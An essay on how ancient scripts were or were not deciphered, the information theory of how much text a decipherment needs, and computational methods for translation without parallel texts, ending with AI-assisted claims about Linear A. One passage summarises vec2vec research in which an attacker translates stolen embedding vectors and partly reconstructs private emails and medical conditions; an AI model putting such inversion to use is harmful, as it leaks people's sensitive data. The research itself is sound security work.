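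Scholars had the anchor for Maya for almost a century before anyone understood it. Around 1566, the Spanish friar Diego de Landa wrote down what he thought was the Maya alphabet. He had apparently read out the Spanish letters and asked a Maya scribe to write the sign for each. The Maya had no alphabet, so the scribe wrote signs for the syllables he heard, such as *be* for the letter *b*. After a French priest published Landa's manuscript in 1864, scholars tried to read the glyphs letter by letter, got nonsense, and mostly decided that the list was worthless.

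In 1952 the Soviet scholar Yuri Knorozov argued that Landa's signs were real but stood for syllables. A word such as *kutz*, which ends in a consonant, would need two signs, with the last vowel left silent. He tested this on the Dresden Codex, a Maya book with pictures, using Yucatec, a Maya language people still speak.

| Place in the codex | Signs | Yucatec word |
|---|---|---|
| Where the number 11 belongs | (damaged)-*lu-ku* | *buluk*, "eleven" |
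| Above a turkey | *ku-tzu* | *kutz*, "turkey" |
| Above a dog | *tzu-lu* | *tzul*, "dog" |

Knorozov took *lu* and *ku* from Landa's list, and the word for the number confirmed them. The word for turkey gave him one new value, *tzu*. The word for dog was a real test, because he already had values for both signs and the picture showed what the word should mean. Eric Thompson, the leading specialist in Maya writing, still rejected Knorozov's approach for the rest of his life. According to the Long Now Foundation, the decipherment made real progress only when scholars accepted that the glyphs might record the ancestors of living Maya languages. Scholars can now read 85% of the glyphs.

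### Linear Elamite, a recent and disputed case

Scribes in southern Iran used Linear Elamite between about 2300 and 1880 BCE. Only about 40 inscriptions survive. Their language, Elamite, has no known relatives, but other scribes wrote it in cuneiform, the wedge-shaped script of Mesopotamia, so scholars know the sounds of many Elamite words and the meanings of some. Decipherers therefore faced an unknown script but a partly known language.

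For over a century, scholars concentrated on the inscriptions of a king called Puzur-Sušinak. Some of these share a stone with cuneiform texts, but the two are not translations of each other and have only names and titles in common. *The Decipherment of Linear Elamite Writing* (Desset, Tabibzadeh and colleagues, 2022) puts the number of signs correctly identified from these matches before 2018 at just 12. ASOR (2022), an American archaeological society, says there was too little material to identify more than a few scattered signs.

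The new material came from silver beakers in a private collection in London. François Desset noticed a repeated group of four signs. The first was already known as *ši* and the last two were identical, which fitted *ši-l-ha-ha*, or Šilhaha, a king of about 1950 BCE. He soon found the names of Eparti, probably Šilhaha's father, and the god Napireša. None of these beakers has a cuneiform text beside the Linear Elamite one, so the names were a guess, but a reasonable one, since similar beakers of the same period carry the same names in cuneiform.

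The longer matches are better evidence. Royal inscriptions reuse the same phrases, and the team found whole clauses in cuneiform texts of a later king that seemed to recur on the beakers. One prayer, about bronze objects for the king's priests, looks like this:

| Script | Text |
|---|---|
| Cuneiform | *ma-ni-ip sa-hi-ip hu-ur-tu ki-ri-pi-up hu-ut-ta-ak-na* |
| Linear Elamite | *ma-ni-p sa-hi-p hu-r-t ki-ri-pu-p hu-t-ta-k-na* |

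Going by the order of the steps Desset and colleagues give, 11 of the 18 positions in the Linear Elamite version hold signs that had already appeared in words they could read, so the match tested the values of those signs. The other seven positions hold five new signs, whose values the team took from the match, although one of them occurs three times and has to be *p* each time.

The team assigned values to 72 signs, which make up 96.3% of the 1,890 signs in the inscriptions they counted. A school tablet from Susa provides some independent support. Read with these values, part of it is an exercise that lists the vowels and then combines them with *p* and with *m*. The tablet is damaged and the team took one value from it, but wrong values would be unlikely to produce such an orderly list. The inscription on another vessel came out as nonsense, and the team excluded it from the count as a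 probable fake. A forger's random signs ought to produce nonsense, but a genuine text would too if the values were wrong.

Specialists have reacted differently to different parts of the claim. Smithsonian Magazine's *Have Scholars Finally Deciphered a Mysterious Ancient Script?* reports that three outside specialists were largely convinced by the readings. Michael Mäder, a linguist at the University of Bern, was not. He told Ewert (2022), in *Mysterious ancient script finally deciphered?*, that only 15 signs had known sounds and another 19 had plausible ones. He also estimated that 30% of the signs stand for whole words, whereas Desset thinks the script is purely phonetic. Jacob Dahl, an Oxford specialist in early writing from Iran, also expects some word signs.

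The disagreement about word signs may be smaller than it looks. The 37 signs the team can't read are about a third of its list but less than 4% of the text, so if Mäder is counting distinct signs, his estimate could be nearly right without affecting most of the readings. His doubts about the sounds are more serious. They would be hard to maintain for the common signs that recur in several of the longer phrases, but easier for a sign whose value depends on one word.

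Another complaint is that the beakers have no documents to show where they came from. Many scholars suspected they were fakes, although tests on the metal pointed to ancient objects. The team's claim that Linear Elamite descends from Proto-Elamite, a script used in the same region at least 500 years earlier, is also disputed. Dahl, in *Proto-Elamite and Linear Elamite, a Misunderstood Relationship?*, objects that anyone who compares about 100 signs with more than 1,500 will find many that look alike, and he illustrates this by matching Proto-Elamite signs with ones from ancient China. He suggests that scribes at Susa dug up old tablets and borrowed the shapes. If he is right, the claim about the script's ancestry fails, but the readings can stand because they depend on names and phrases rather than on shapes.

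Even if the readings are right, the texts remain hard to understand. Hammer (2025), in *Decoding the lost scripts of the ancient world*, reports that Desset can sound out 1,810 of 1,863 signs but can make sense of only a few words. By April 2026 he was working with 45 inscriptions, according to a news report reproduced in Language Log's *Decipherment of Linear Elamite, part 2* (2026). The added texts could show whether the sound values published in 2022 work on inscriptions that were not used to work them out.

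### What the unread scripts lack

Linear A, the script of Crete before the Greeks took control, is like Linear Elamite but without the cuneiform texts. The people who created Linear B took most of their signs from it, so scholars can give many Linear A signs their Linear B sounds. These sounds are probably at least roughly right. For example, one group of signs reads *pa-i-to*, the Linear B spelling of the Cretan town of Phaistos. Yet most of the results match no known language, and Perono Cacciafoco, who has studied the script since 1999, told Hammer that they were "gibberish".

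The Linear A accounts reveal a few meanings. The word *ku-ro* comes before the sums of columns, so it must mean something like "total", as the word in that position does in Linear B. The American scholar Cyrus Gordon connected *ku-ro* with the Semitic *kull*, "all", and argued that the language was Semitic. But a single resemblance is weak evidence. Latin *habere* and English *have* look related and mean the same thing, yet they come from different roots. To show that two languages are related, a linguist needs many words whose sounds correspond regularly. Perono Cacciafoco's team used a computer to compare possible readings of Linear A with the vocabularies of Egyptian, Hittite, Luwian and other ancient languages, and after three years had found no match.

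Kober's method doesn't help much with Linear A either, because it depended on words whose endings change. Elizabeth Barber, author of a 1974 book on archaeological decipherment, observes in Language Log's *Decipherment of Linear A* (2023) that Linear A shows almost no such inflection. A long bilingual text would help most, though a related language would also do if one survives in another record. Learning the sounds of the remaining signs would help much less.

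Rongorongo, the script of Easter Island, has almost the opposite problem. Its language was presumably an older form of the Rapa Nui that islanders still speak, but nobody knows which sounds, if any, the signs stand for. The computational linguist Richard Sproat told the Long Now Foundation that the script should be a decipherer's dream. There are perhaps 12,000 signs on 26 tablets, and some of the texts are long. But slave raids and disease in the 1860s killed most of the people who might have explained the signs, and no one has found a name or bilingual text from which to start. Scholars have recognised a lunar calendar on one tablet, so they know the subject of that passage but not its words. The signs may also have been memory aids for reciting chants, not a record of full sentences. In that case, even someone who knew the language perfectly could not recover the text from the signs.

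The Indus signs, from what is now Pakistan and north-western India, lack nearly everything that made other scripts readable. Archaeologists have found about 4,000 inscriptions, mostly on small seals, but they average only about five signs each. There is no bilingual text, and scholars who think the signs are writing disagree about whether the language was an early relative of Tamil, an early form of Sanskrit, or something else.

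The Finnish scholar Asko Parpola made the best-known proposal. In Tamil, *min* means both "fish" and "star", so he suggested that the common fish sign stood for "star", as a picture of a bee might stand for the English word "be". Signs before the fish would then name particular planets. His colleague Iravatham Mahadevan also favoured a Tamil-like language but thought the same sign represented a sea nymph. The inscriptions are too short to settle the question, because each reading has to fit only two or three neighbouring signs.

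| Script | Amount of text | Sounds | Language | What would help most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear A | About 7,400 signs | Probably known for many signs | Unknown | A bilingual text or a related language |
| Rongorongo | About 12,000 signs | Unknown | Probably an older form of Rapa Nui | Names or words that fix some sounds |
| Indus | About 4,000 very short inscriptions | Unknown | Disputed | A bilingual text, or at least a long text |

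### How much text is enough?

In 1949 the American mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how much of a coded message a codebreaker needs before only one solution makes sense. This amount is the unicity distance:

unicity distance = key entropy ÷ redundancy per sign.

The key is the table of what each sign stands for. If every table is equally likely, the key entropy is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible tables. A code that replaces each of the 26 letters with another has 26 × 25 × 24 × … × 1 possible tables, about 4 × 10²⁶, so its key entropy is 88.4 bits.

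Redundancy measures how predictable the language is. A letter chosen at random from 26 carries log₂ 26 = 4.7 bits. A letter in English text carries only about 1.5 bits, since a reader can often guess what comes next. The difference of 3.2 bits is the redundancy, and it helps rule out wrong tables. Pommerening, in *Theoretical Security*, therefore calculates 88.4 ÷ 3.2 = 27.6, or about 28 letters. With much less text, several tables may turn the message into good English. The formula is approximate. For a code that shifts every letter by the same number of places, it gives 1.5 letters, while Pommerening's own example suggested about five.

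The same calculation works for a syllabary of 87 signs, about the size of Linear B. There are 87 × 86 × 85 × … × 1 possible tables matching signs to syllables, so identifying the right one takes about 440 bits. The redundancy depends on the language and the spelling, so the table below includes several values for it.

| Code | Key entropy | Redundancy per sign | Text needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 letters, English | 88 bits | 3.2 bits | 28 letters |
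| 87 syllables | 440 bits | 3 bits | 147 signs |
| 87 syllables | 440 bits | 2 bits | 220 signs |
| 87 syllables | 440 bits | 1 bit | 440 signs |

These figures look far too low. Linear A has many times as much text and is still unread, and Linear B also had far more text long before anyone could read it. One reason for the gap is that the unicity distance is the amount of text needed for only one solution to fit, and finding that solution by hand may take far more. A more important reason is that the formula assumes a known language. To recognise the right answer, a decipherer has to know which sequences of sounds are likely in that language. For most of his work on Linear B, Ventris compared the signs with Etruscan, which would have failed however many tablets he had.

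A decipherer who must try 100 languages that scholars know well needs only a few more signs of text than one who already knows which language it is, because the key entropy rises by log₂ 100, or less than 7 bits. The danger for Linear A is that its language is not among the 100. The formula can't be used in that case, because nobody can calculate the redundancy of an unknown language in advance.

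Barber uses her own method to estimate how much text a provable decipherment needs. She thinks there is barely enough Linear A if its language is one that scholars already understand, and too little if it is unrelated to any they know. There may also be too little if the language is Semitic. In Semitic languages, a word's consonants carry its basic meaning and its vowels carry much of its grammar, but each Linear A sign combines a consonant with a vowel and so would mix the two. Barber adds that with less text than is needed to prove a decipherment, nobody can disprove one either. This applies to recent claims to have read Linear A with AI as much as to older ones.

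Shannon's formula also shows why it is dangerous to let signs have several values. Suppose a decipherer may choose between *k* values each time a sign occurs. Every sign then adds log₂ *k* bits of freedom, which have to come off the redundancy:

text needed = key entropy ÷ (redundancy per sign − log₂ *k*).

With 2 bits of redundancy and two values per sign, the 87-sign syllabary needs 440 ÷ (2 − 1) = 440 signs of text, twice as many as before. With four values per sign, the denominator is zero, and no amount of text is enough. A fixed spelling rule, such as always leaving out a final *s*, does less damage because the decipherer must apply it consistently.

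### Can statistics show that signs write a language?

Steve Farmer, Richard Sproat and Michael Witzel argued in *The Collapse of the Indus-Script Thesis* (2004) that nobody can decipher the Indus signs because they are not writing. They pointed out that although the civilisation lasted for centuries, its longest inscription on a single surface has only 17 signs, and no writing tools survive. Signs also repeat within an inscription less often than they would if they stood for sounds, and many occur only once in the whole collection. The three thought the signs were more likely to be emblems of gods, families or offices, like the symbols on a coat of arms.

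Defenders replied that longer texts could have been on cloth or leaves, which would have rotted. They also noted that seals elsewhere in the ancient world often carry only a name and title, and that the Indus signs appear in a regular order. These replies show that the signs could be writing, but they depend partly on texts no one has found. So several researchers have tried to settle the question by measuring patterns in the signs.

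Researchers have considered whether signs follow Zipf's law. In a long English text, the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on. Signs that follow the law may look like a language, but city sizes follow it too, and so do the "words" produced by hitting typewriter keys at random, including the space bar. Following the law is therefore very weak evidence that signs are writing, though failing to follow it could be evidence against some kinds of writing.

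Rajesh Rao and colleagues used a different measure in *Entropic Evidence for Linguistic Structure in the Indus Script* (2009). Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty about the next sign for someone who knows the current one:

H = −Σ p(a) p(b|a) log₂ p(b|a),

where p(a) is how often sign *a* occurs, p(b|a) is how often *b* follows it, and the sum covers all pairs. If every sign had only one possible successor, H would be 0. If any of 400 signs could follow with equal probability, it would be log₂ 400, or 8.6 bits. Languages fall between these extremes, since grammar and spelling restrict what comes next without fixing it.

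The study compared the Indus signs with English, Sanskrit, Old Tamil and Sumerian, and also with DNA, proteins and a computer program. It included two artificial systems, one with signs in nearly random order and one with signs in a rigid order. The results for the Indus signs were close to those for the languages. Rao and colleagues treated this as one piece of evidence that the signs were writing and did not claim it as proof.

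The comparison with artificial systems made the result look stronger than it was. Few real systems of emblems are completely random or completely rigid, so most would also fall between those extremes. Sproat and other critics pointed out that signs drawn independently, with no grammar, can have a similar conditional entropy if some are much more common than others.

In *A Statistical Comparison of Written Language and Nonlinguistic Symbol Systems* (2014), Sproat made a comparison that had been missing, between a range of written languages and real symbols that do not record speech. These symbols included totem poles, the emblems of Mesopotamian gods, decorations on Pennsylvania barns and the icons in weather forecasts. None of the published tests separated the two groups reliably. Two measures did much better. One was a test from an earlier paper with a new cut-off. The other was new and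 measured how often a repeated sign comes immediately after itself. Such repeats are common in weather icons, where three sunny days give three suns in a row, but much less common in writing, where a sign usually comes back after several others. Both measures classified the Indus signs as non-linguistic.

That is fairly weak evidence against writing. A sign has little room to recur in a five-sign inscription, so the repetition measure may be detecting how short the texts are. Sproat also chose the measures and cut-offs that worked on his own collection, and they might misclassify an unusual script. The same difficulty affects Proto-Elamite. Dahl once proposed that some of its signs form a syllabary for personal names, but he now warns that their number and repetition would also fit livestock brands or the symbols on Pictish stones in Scotland. Such statistics can show that signs have an order,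 but so do the signs in many systems that are not languages.

### How scholars test a reading

A decipherment should let different people reach the same reading independently. The best-known test of this took place in 1857. Many educated people doubted that anyone could read Assyrian cuneiform. One sign could have several sounds and could also stand for a whole word, so critics suspected that the decipherers were picking whichever value suited them. The photography pioneer William Henry Fox Talbot translated a long inscription of the Assyrian king Tiglath-Pileser I and sent it in a sealed packet to the Royal Asiatic Society in London. He proposed that others do the same before any translation appeared in print.

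Henry Rawlinson, Edward Hincks and Jules Oppert took part. A panel of scholars opened the four packets and found that the translations agreed on the general sense and often on the wording. Rawlinson and Hincks, the most experienced, agreed most closely. Talbot's version was vaguer, and Oppert's differed in more places. The disagreements were mostly about rare words and difficult passages, as one would expect from translators with a basically sound method but incomplete knowledge of the language.

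The four men worked apart during the trial, but they had learned from one another's publications for years. Their agreement showed that the method left much less to personal choice than the critics supposed. It could not rule out a mistake that all four had accepted beforehand. Scholars can only rule that out with evidence that none of the decipherers had seen when they fixed the signs' values.

New finds can confirm a decipherment. In 1866 the German Egyptologist Karl Richard Lepsius found a stone at Tanis, in the Nile Delta, with another decree in hieroglyphs, demotic and Greek. A translation of the hieroglyphs using the system of Champollion, who had died over thirty years earlier, agreed with the Greek. A tablet that excavators found at Ugarit in the 1950s lists letters of the Ugaritic alphabet beside syllables in Babylonian cuneiform. It is in effect an ancient key to the sound values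 that Bauer and his colleagues had worked out two decades earlier. The tripod tablet also confirmed the decipherment of Linear B.

Failed decipherments usually leave the reader much more freedom. In the 17th century, the Jesuit scholar Athanasius Kircher interpreted each hieroglyph as a symbol of a religious idea. He read one cartouche as a long statement about Osiris, sacred ceremonies and the benefits of the Nile, when it contained only the name of the pharaoh Apries. His method had no rule that would lead a second person to the same reading, and no text could have shown him wrong.

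The Phaistos disc, a clay disc from Crete with 241 stamped signs, has attracted many attempted decipherments. In Barber's favourite, the text is a double hymn to Zeus and the Minotaur. Another, which Chadwick quotes, includes a line about the white of eggs. Ancient texts can be very odd, so an odd translation isn't necessarily wrong. But nobody has found another text in the same signs on which to test the proposed sign values.

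Many people have tried to read the Indus seals under these conditions. The Indian state of Tamil Nadu has offered a million dollars for a proven solution. Sukumar Rajagopal, a software engineer in Chennai, told Hammer that he had deciphered 70 of the 4,200 seals "with confidence", and he believes that about half of all the seals record events in the sky. Another amateur in the same city, Sumangali Kidambi Venkatesan, starts from a related language and reads most of them as shipping labels. In one of his translations, a clever trapper from the mountains sends something by boat to a farmer. The inscription is short, but the translation has more than twenty English words, most of which he must have supplied himself.

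## Can a computer decipher a language without parallel texts?

Hans Bauer read Ugaritic by trying sound values until Semitic words appeared, and a computer can do much the same faster. It maps the unknown signs to known letters, scores how closely the result resembles a known language, and searches for mappings with better scores. This doesn't require a bilingual text, but the program must have a known language to score against.

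No program can try every mapping between two scripts. If each of 30 Ugaritic signs could match any of 23 Hebrew characters, there would be 23³⁰ possible mappings, or about 7 × 10⁴⁰. Programs instead alternate between finding cognates, which are words in the two languages that descend from the same ancestral word, and working out which signs correspond. Each task helps with the other, because known cognates can be compared to match their signs, and matched signs make it possible to recognize more cognates. A program starts with a rough guess at either the cognates or the sign matches, uses it to improve the other, and repeats.

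### Ugaritic and Linear B as tests

In 2010, Benjamin Snyder, Regina Barzilay and Kevin Knight built the first system to decipher a real lost language without parallel texts. It matched Ugaritic letters and words to Hebrew ones at the same time, and found the right Hebrew word for 60.4% of the cognates. The researchers had given it a lot of help, including expectations about how the two alphabets should match and Hebrew words already divided into stems, prefixes and suffixes. Little of this help would carry over to another pair of languages.

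Luo, Cao and Barzilay (2019), in *Neural Decipherment via Minimum-Cost Flow*, replaced most of that help with general facts about related languages. Corresponding characters tend to occur in similar places in words, and sounds rarely change order. A word usually has only one cognate in the other language, and related languages share many cognates.

The system has two parts. One is a neural network that reads a word in the lost language and predicts the spelling of its cognate, letter by letter. It represents the characters of both languages as mixtures of the same small set of vectors, so that a sign and a letter with similar roles can end up close together. Training penalises the network for jumping around in the lost word:

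penalty = Σ (pₜ − pₜ₋₁ − 1)²,

where pₜ is the average position in the lost word that the network draws on when it predicts letter t. If it takes the signs in order, the penalty is zero. If it jumps from the first sign to the fourth, that step adds (4 − 1 − 1)² = 4. A Linear B sign usually corresponds to two Greek letters, so for Linear B the formula compares letters that are two places apart.

The other part decides which words to pair. For every lost word and every known word, it estimates a cost, the number of letters one would have to add, delete or change to turn the network's prediction into the known word. It then looks for the cheapest set of pairs overall. Suppose there are two words on each side, with these costs:

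| | Known word X | Known word Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Lost word A** | 1 | 2 |
| **Lost word B** | 2 | 6 |

Both lost words are closest to X. If A is paired with X, its better match, B is left with Y and the total is 7. Pairing A with Y and B with X gives a total of 4. Mathematicians call finding the lowest total a minimum-cost flow problem, because it is like sending water through a network of pipes as cheaply as possible. Each word has a pipe that can carry only one unit, so it can't appear in two pairs. The researchers set the total amount of water, which is the number of pairs to find.

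At the start, every possible pair has the same weight. The network trains on these weighted pairs, its predictions set new costs for the flow calculation, and that calculation produces new pairs. The system blends the new pairs with the old ones so that one bad round doesn't discard good matches. It then retrains the network from scratch, because a network that has learned from bad pairs tends not to recover.

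| Test | Word lists | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ugaritic, easy version | Cognates only | 93.5% |
| Ugaritic, realistic version | 7,353 Ugaritic and 41,263 Hebrew words, including many with no match | 65.9% |
| Linear B, easy version | 919 words and their 919 Greek equivalents | 84.7% |
| Linear B, names only | 919 words and 455 Greek names | 67.3% |

On the realistic Ugaritic test, the system scored 5.5 percentage points higher than that of Snyder and his colleagues, without using the information about Hebrew word structure. There was no earlier system to compare the Linear B results with. Random pairing would get about one of the 919 words right on average, so even the harder test shows that spelling patterns alone contain a great deal of information.

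Most of the method's accuracy came from general facts about language. When Luo and colleagues removed the penalty for jumping around, accuracy on Ugaritic fell from 65.9% to zero. It also fell to zero without a direct link between each sign and the letter predicted from it, and to 8.6% without the flow calculation. Without such guidance, a powerful network found mappings that scored well by its own measure but were wrong.

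### Why this was easier than Ventris's problem

The test with names imitates Ventris's search for Cretan towns on the tablets, but the program had a much better list than he did. Luo and colleagues took their words from a modern lexicon of Linear B, which exists only because Ventris deciphered the script. They also left out uncertain translations, so every one of the 455 Greek names had a counterpart among the Linear B words.

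They also told the program that the language was Greek, which Ventris didn't believe until the last few weeks of the decipherment. This difference matters most because the flow calculation returns as many word pairs as it was set to find, even if the language is wrong. With an Etruscan word list, it would have matched Linear B words to Etruscan ones. The accuracy figures come from comparing the output with the known answers, which nobody has for an unread script.

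The scores also cover only part of the language. The Ugaritic data contains 2,214 cognates among 7,353 words, so 65.9% accuracy on the cognates leaves most of the vocabulary untranslated. A person who could read those words could use them to start working out the rest, as Bauer and Dhorme did, but the program doesn't attempt this step.

### Texts without spaces, and a language with no known relative

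Many unread texts have no reliable breaks between words, and scholars often don't know which language to compare them with. *Deciphering Undersegmented Ancient Scripts Using Phonetic Prior* (Luo, Hartmann and colleagues, 2020) tries to deal with both problems. Its program searches each inscription for stretches of text that could be cognates of words on a list from a known language, and leaves the rest unmatched. It also uses information about how people make sounds. For example, *b* and *p* are both made by closing the lips, so one can easily turn into the other over time, whereas *k* is unlikely to turn into *m*.

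On Ugaritic, where the words are already separate, the new program reached 77.8%. Gothic, an extinct Germanic language that scholars can read, was the more revealing test. The researchers removed all the spaces, gave the program no sound values, and counted an answer as correct if the right match was among its top ten. The program succeeded 82% of the time when matching Gothic to Proto-Germanic, the reconstructed ancestor of the Germanic languages, but only 21% with Old Norse and 5% with Old English. When the researchers gave it the sound of every letter, the figures for Old Norse and Old English rose to 60% and 50%.

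Gothic, Old Norse and Old English are all Germanic, so a known relative may help little unless it is a close one. Even the 82% is inflated, because linguists reconstructed Proto-Germanic partly from Gothic, and the word lists contained only stems with a match in the Gothic text.

Iberian, which was written in what is now Spain between the 6th and 1st centuries BCE, is still undeciphered. Scholars know roughly how it sounded, partly from bilingual coins, but they can't understand it. A Latin bronze tablet lists Iberian soldiers to whom Rome gave citizenship, which helps scholars recognise personal names in Iberian texts. Given 64 Latin name elements, the program had to find their known Iberian equivalents in the inscriptions. The right match was among its top ten guesses 60% of the time without sound values and 75% with them. This shows that the program can find names in text where the words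 aren't clearly separated, but it doesn't translate any Iberian.

The researchers then used the program to look for a relative. If two languages are close, it should match a large part of the text with high confidence. This measure picked out the right relatives for Gothic and Ugaritic. For Iberian no language stood out, and even Basque, long the favourite candidate, did only slightly better than the others. Luo and colleagues attribute that small advantage to similar sounds and a few shared number words. The result fits the view of most specialists that Iberian has no known living relative. For an unread script, a program that can report no match is more useful than one that always produces a translation, though it can only rule out the languages it was given.

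### Matching the shapes of two vocabularies

Cognates don't help with languages whose words sound nothing alike, such as English and Chinese. Another method ignores spelling and compares how words are used. A program reads a large amount of text in one language and gives each word a vector, called an embedding. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, so "cat" ends up near "dog" and far from "parliament". The same should be true of their Chinese equivalents, because people write about cats, dogs and parliaments in much the same contexts in both languages.

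If the relations match closely enough, the two clouds of points have nearly the same shape but face in different directions. Translation then means finding the rotation that lays one cloud over the other. In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017), Alexis Conneau and colleagues found a first rotation by adversarial training. One network learns to tell rotated vectors of the first language from real vectors of the second, while the rotation changes to make this harder. When the network can hardly tell them apart, the clouds roughly overlap. The program then takes words that are each other's nearest neighbours as a provisional dictionary and calculates the rotation *W* that minimises

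Σ ‖W xᵢ − yᵢ‖²,

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the vectors of a pair in the dictionary. The better rotation gives a better dictionary, and the cycle repeats.

This can only work if the clouds are irregular. A perfectly round cloud would fit over another in any position, so there would be no way to tell which position was right. The clouds must also be irregular in the same way, which is a strong assumption. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić tested that assumption in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2018). The method's first choice was right for about 82% of words from English to Spanish, but for almost none from English to Estonian, Finnish or Greek. The method failed even for English and Spanish when the vectors came from very different kinds of text.

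In that study, accuracy for the three difficult languages rose from nearly zero to between 28% and 43% when the program started from words spelled identically in both languages, such as names and numerals. The failures were therefore due partly to the search for a first rotation, not only to differences in shape.

Learning good vectors also takes far more text than survives in lost languages. Luo and colleagues point out that ancient languages typically have a few thousand surviving words at most. This limitation doesn't apply to models that reason in vectors, because researchers can run them as often as they like.

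### A sign table and a matrix

A rotation has far more unknowns than a table of signs. A program needs a matrix with d × d entries to convert vectors of *d* numbers into other vectors of *d* numbers. Limiting the matrix to rotations leaves d(d − 1)/2 free choices, a little under half as many.

| Code | Unknowns in a table or matrix | If the matrix is a rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Syllabary of 87 signs | 87 | |
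| Word vectors of 300 numbers | 90,000 | 44,850 |
| Passage vectors of 768 numbers | 589,824 | 294,528 |
| Activations of 4,096 numbers | 16,777,216 | 8,386,560 |

Finding the matrix is not hopeless despite these figures, because each vector supplies far more information than a written sign. A nearly correct rotation also puts most vectors near the right place, so a program can improve it in small steps. With 768 suitable pairs of matching vectors, the program could solve for all 589,824 entries exactly by ordinary algebra, but finding the matrix without such pairs is hard.

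### Translating between two models' vectors

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, managed this for embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole passages of text. Search tools use them to find passages with similar meanings, but each embedding model has its own system, so vectors from different models usually can't be compared directly. They imagined an attacker who has stolen a database of vectors without the texts or the model that made them. The attacker knows only that the texts were in English, but can run a different embedding model.

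Their program, vec2vec, converts vectors from either model into a shared space and then into the other model's space. Adversarial training makes the converted vectors resemble real ones, but this isn't enough, because the program could still convert the vector for a passage about football into a realistic vector for a passage about tax. The training therefore also requires that a vector converted to the other space and back return to where it started, and that vectors that were close together stay close together. When the researchers removed either requirement in a test on one pair of models, the program found no correct matches.

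They trained it on a million passages for each model, with no passage in both sets. To test it, they converted the vector of a new passage and checked whether the other model's true vector for that passage was the closest to the result among 8,192 candidates (800 for tweets). Three of the five main models share the same underlying network, BERT, and their vectors mostly matched without any translation, so the table below leaves out pairs of BERT models.

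| Material | Correct vector came first |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers like those in training | 82% to 100% |
| Tweets | 53% to 100% |
| Medical records | 1% to 60% |
| Ordinary passages, to or from CLIP, a model trained partly on images | 0% to 72% |

The top row is remarkable because, without translation, the correct vector's average rank was about 4,100, no better than chance. The results in the other rows vary widely, so the match between models is less universal than the paper's title suggests, especially for specialised text.

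Finding the right vector is also easier than recovering what a passage said. For the medical records, Jha and colleagues used the translated vectors to pick ten likely conditions from a list of 2,673. When the two models had different underlying networks, at least one of the ten conditions was correct for 9% to 36% of records, compared with at least 76% when they used a model's own vectors. Pairs of BERT models reached 36% to 90%, but their untranslated vectors did even better. Jha and colleagues also reconstructed text from 50 emails of the defunct energy company Enron. A language model judged that up to 80% of the reconstructions revealed something about the original, which is a fairly low bar. An email asking for approval of an expense report came out as a garbled line about an "upcoming expense statement". Text like this could still leak sensitive information, but it isn't clear enough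 for a reader to follow an argument.

The method needs a lot of data. With a million vectors from one model and 50,000 from the other, it put the correct vector first 81% of the time in one test, but with 10,000 instead of 50,000, it did so only 1% of the time. Adversarial training is also unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result. A later method, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), aligns the vectors using linear transformations, which suggests that a matrix of the kind described above may be enough for some models.

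Vec2vec's advantage over scholars of Linear A was a second model that had learned to represent the same sort of English text for the same purpose. By a crude measure, it had no more data for its task than they have for theirs. Its 50,000 vectors of 768 numbers provide about 65 numbers for each entry in the matrix, while the Linear A texts, with about 7,400 signs in total, provide roughly 100 occurrences of each distinct sign.

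Jha and colleagues conjecture that models trained with the same objective on the same kind of data converge on a common geometry. If that holds for reasoning, researchers could translate an unreadable model's latent vectors into the space of a model they already understand. But training a model to reason in vectors changes the objective, and the evidence from passage embeddings doesn't show whether models would still share a geometry after that change.

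### When is translation without parallel text possible?

*A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Gruber, Kalai and Paradise, 2023) analyzes how a computer could translate without parallel texts. Whales and people, for example, have no bilingual texts and may not talk about the same things. The theory assumes a set of possible translators, one of which is right, and a way to judge how plausible an English text is, such as a language model. A program applies each translator to the whale messages and keeps the one whose output is most plausible.

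A simplified version shows why this can work. Suppose each wrong translator turns a message into obvious nonsense with probability *α*, independently each time. The chance that it gets through *n* messages undetected is (1 − α)ⁿ. To eliminate *N* wrong translators, a program therefore needs roughly

n ≈ ln N ÷ α

messages. The number of candidates enters only through its logarithm, as it does in Shannon's unicity distance. For the possible tables of an 87-sign syllabary, ln N is about 305. If a wrong table produces obvious nonsense in a tenth of texts, about 3,000 texts should be enough.

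In theory, complex languages are easier to translate than very simple codes. A wrong translation of a long, varied message is likely to contain some nonsense, but many wrong translations of a simple code make sense. The five-sign Indus seals have this problem. The two languages must also share some subjects. If whales talk about things that English texts never mention, the right translation may look like nonsense and the program will reject it.

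Both conditions matter for latent reasoning. A model's steps in solving a hard problem are probably complex enough to rule out many wrong readings. But if some steps have no English equivalent, even the most plausible candidate translation will be wrong. The theory also addresses only how much data would be enough to identify the right translation. Finding it among so many candidates may take an impractical amount of computing.

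### Claims to have read Linear A and the Indus signs with AI

General-purpose language models have made it much easier to try these methods. They can write the programs, organise the inscriptions and test a guess against all of them in minutes. Yannis Assael, who has developed AI for restoring damaged Greek inscriptions, doubts that neural networks suit decipherment itself. He told Long Now's *The Codes AI Can't Crack* that decipherment is a matching problem with few characters, whereas neural networks need a lot of data. A modern language model has already learned a great deal about known languages, but it can't supply a relative of Linear A's language if none survives.

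In June 2026 Tom Di Mino, a self-taught AI engineer in New York State, said that he had deciphered Linear A as an extinct Semitic language. *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (AI Clambake, 2026), whose author knows Di Mino socially, reports that he proposed sounds for 40 signs, including 13 that nobody had been able to read, and translated 408 words. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build programs that searched and compared the inscriptions. *Cracking the code* (Adkins, 2026) emphasises that the central idea was his own.

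That idea concerned a prayer formula from hilltop shrines and other sacred sites. Its first word appears in different forms at five sites and contains sign 301, which has no accepted sound. Di Mino read the sign as *na*, which combined with the following *w* and *y* sounds to give N-W-Y, a Semitic root meaning "to dwell". He interpreted the text as a prayer to a goddess, similar to later Hebrew prayers.

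He had a lot of freedom in choosing *na*. Hebrew has other roots of the same shape, with meanings such as "hope", "command" and "join", and a different value for the sign would have led to one of those. The reading would be much stronger if *na* also produced suitable words in inscriptions he hadn't used to choose it. The 408 translations aren't enough to confirm the reading, because a decipherer who is free to pick both the sounds and the Semitic words can build a long list from a wrong starting point.

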